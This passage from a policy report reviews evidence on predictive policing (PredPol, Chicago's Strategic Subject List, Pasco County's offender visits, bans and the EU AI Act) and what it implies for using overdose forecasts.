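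The software had about the same success rate in the Los Angeles trial that its founders cite in its favor. In the Southwest division's silent test, it chose 40 boxes a day for 117 days, or 4,680 boxes, and 46 crimes happened inside them. That is about one crime for every hundred boxes, compared with one for every 234 boxes the analyst chose. A box the size of a city block will seldom have a burglary in a given 12 hours, however well someone chooses it, so a low success rate does not by itself show that the software failed.

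The Plainfield figure is the share of predictions that came true, while the accuracy figures from Los Angeles and Kent are the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. A forecast can capture a larger share of crimes than its competitors even when almost all of its predictions are wrong. To learn whether the software was worth buying, Plainfield would have needed to know how often a simple map of past crimes was right.

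The low rate still matters, because an officer who expects a crime in the box will be wrong about 99 times in 100 and may treat whoever is there as the predicted offender.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot, when the list had 426 names. The list's model used networks of people whom police had arrested together. District commanders received the names and decided for themselves what to do.

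Saunders and colleagues matched people on the list with others who had similar estimated chances of being on it, then compared their outcomes. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, and the city's homicide trend did not change. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases. Matching can't account for every difference between the groups, so the list may not have caused all of the extra arrests.

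The list then grew to cover anyone arrested in the previous four years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had scores by July 2018. One version counted narcotics arrests toward the score, so a drug arrest could raise a person's rank on a list about gun violence. Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score, although being shot was one of the model's main predictors.

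The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Every officer could see them, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff did, and prosecutors sometimes received the scores. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16.3% as gang members.

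The department described the list partly as a way to connect people with social services. Its rules also allowed harsher charges for a later offense if a person had received an official warning, even if they had never been convicted. When Chicago ended the program in November 2019, only the first version had been evaluated.

*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student honors thesis, found a further sign of harm. People eligible for the pilot list were about twice as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges, and the difference came mainly from those with past drug arrests. One explanation is that police arrested them on weaker evidence. A single student thesis isn't enough to settle this, but the result deserves a follow-up because people with drug arrests are the ones an overdose program most needs to reach.

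Another Chicago program used risk scores to offer help. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the program, which provided an 18-month job and therapy. An algorithm and community workers each referred men, and both methods found people at extreme risk. In a randomized trial of 2,456 people, the program produced no statistically significant change in the main measure of serious violence. Referring people to a job is probably much less harmful than giving their names to police, but it still needs testing.

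### Repeated visits in Pasco County

The clearest harm to individuals was in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office began using an algorithm in 2011 to identify likely future offenders. Deputies visited those people more than 12,500 times, according to a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation that The Markup summarizes. At least a tenth of the people on the list were minors, many of whom had only one or two previous arrests.

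R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that deputies often came at night, and that former deputies described orders to pressure people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the sheriff's office settled a federal civil rights lawsuit. It paid $105,000 to four residents, admitted violating their First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendment rights, and agreed never to run such a program again.

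The algorithm may have been no worse at predicting crime than Chicago's. Most of the harm came from the visits, which offered little help and continued whether or not the person had done anything wrong. Some overdose programs also send officers to people's homes after an overdose to offer treatment. Their purpose is different, but a program should at least let people refuse further visits and should record how many each person receives.

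Harm from a place-based forecast is usually harder to trace. In Elgin, police arrested a man for trespassing at the housing complex that PredPol often flagged, and his girlfriend, who lived there with their three children, received an eviction notice. The arrest happened during a predicted crime period, but the police said the software had not led to it. The national association of prosecutors asked some of its members, and none had heard of PredPol coming up in a case. Someone whose arrest began with a forecast may therefore never learn about the forecast and so be unable to challenge it in court.

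### Bans and the gaps they leave

In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. A city's ban binds only its own departments, so it would not stop a county sheriff or a federal task force from using forecasts nearby. A ban on crime forecasts may also leave police free to use a health agency's overdose map, because the map predicts medical emergencies.

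Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so a system that ranked neighborhoods by expected drug crime would fall outside it, even if police used the ranking to decide whom to stop.

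Britain plans to expand place-based forecasting. In August 2025 the government announced an initial £4 million for an interactive crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, which would combine data from police, local councils and social services. Earlier that year, Amnesty International UK had called for a ban on predictive policing, arguing that such systems repeat the racial bias in police records. Adding social services data could make the map more accurate, but people who learn that their requests for help are used in police forecasts may become less willing to ask, and drug treatment depends heavily on that willingness.

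### Which systems remain

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. It had closed LASER, a program that focused on individuals, in 2019. PredPol's maker, later renamed Geolitica, no longer sells its software under that name. R Street reports that SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and now sells forecasting as part of a wider set of police products.

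New York's police department uses Patternizr to find burglaries, robberies and thefts that may share an offender. It works from reported crimes and does not predict who will offend. Many departments run real-time crime centers, which combine cameras, databases and other sources and may include some forecasting. R Street describes this as a shift in branding from predicting crime to "data fusion."

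This makes it hard to count the departments that still use forecasts. Even in PredPol's time, The Markup found activists in at least six cities who did not know their police used it, and one Louisiana sheriff's office refused to confirm that it did. A forecast that is one feature of a larger product is even easier to miss. City councils that want to know whether police use overdose data this way would have to ask about each data source and what officers may do with it, because the product's name may not make this clear.

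### What carries over to overdose forecasts

The success rate would be even lower for overdoses. A block group that PROVIDENT flags has about 0.49 overdose deaths in six months. If nonfatal overdoses are about eleven times as common as deaths, as in the Indianapolis ambulance records, it has roughly six overdoses of any kind. Officers in Los Angeles spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box. Six months contain about 8,760 half-hours, so the chance that an overdose would begin during a half-hour visit is about 1 in 1,500. A patrol sent to a flagged neighborhood would almost never come across an overdose, but it could easily find someone carrying drugs.

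Outreach workers would not meet many overdoses in progress either, but their visits can still help. The naloxone they leave behind still works the next day, and someone who starts buprenorphine is safer while treatment continues. The deterrent effect of a patrol probably fades within hours, so Los Angeles needed new boxes every shift, while a health department can plan with six-month forecasts.

The evidence on bias applies less well to opioid predictions. The Los Angeles test concerned property crimes that victims reported, so it is weak evidence that police would avoid bias in any drug arrests they might make in neighborhoods flagged for overdoses.

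Chicago and Shreveport also show how easily a forecast's use can change after its release. Rhode Island tried to prevent this with passwords and signed promises not to share forecasts with police. Those measures address the gaps that Chicago's inspectors found, but only if someone checks who opens the map and what they do with it. Chicago's police department did not monitor this, which is partly why its senior staff did not know who had the scores.
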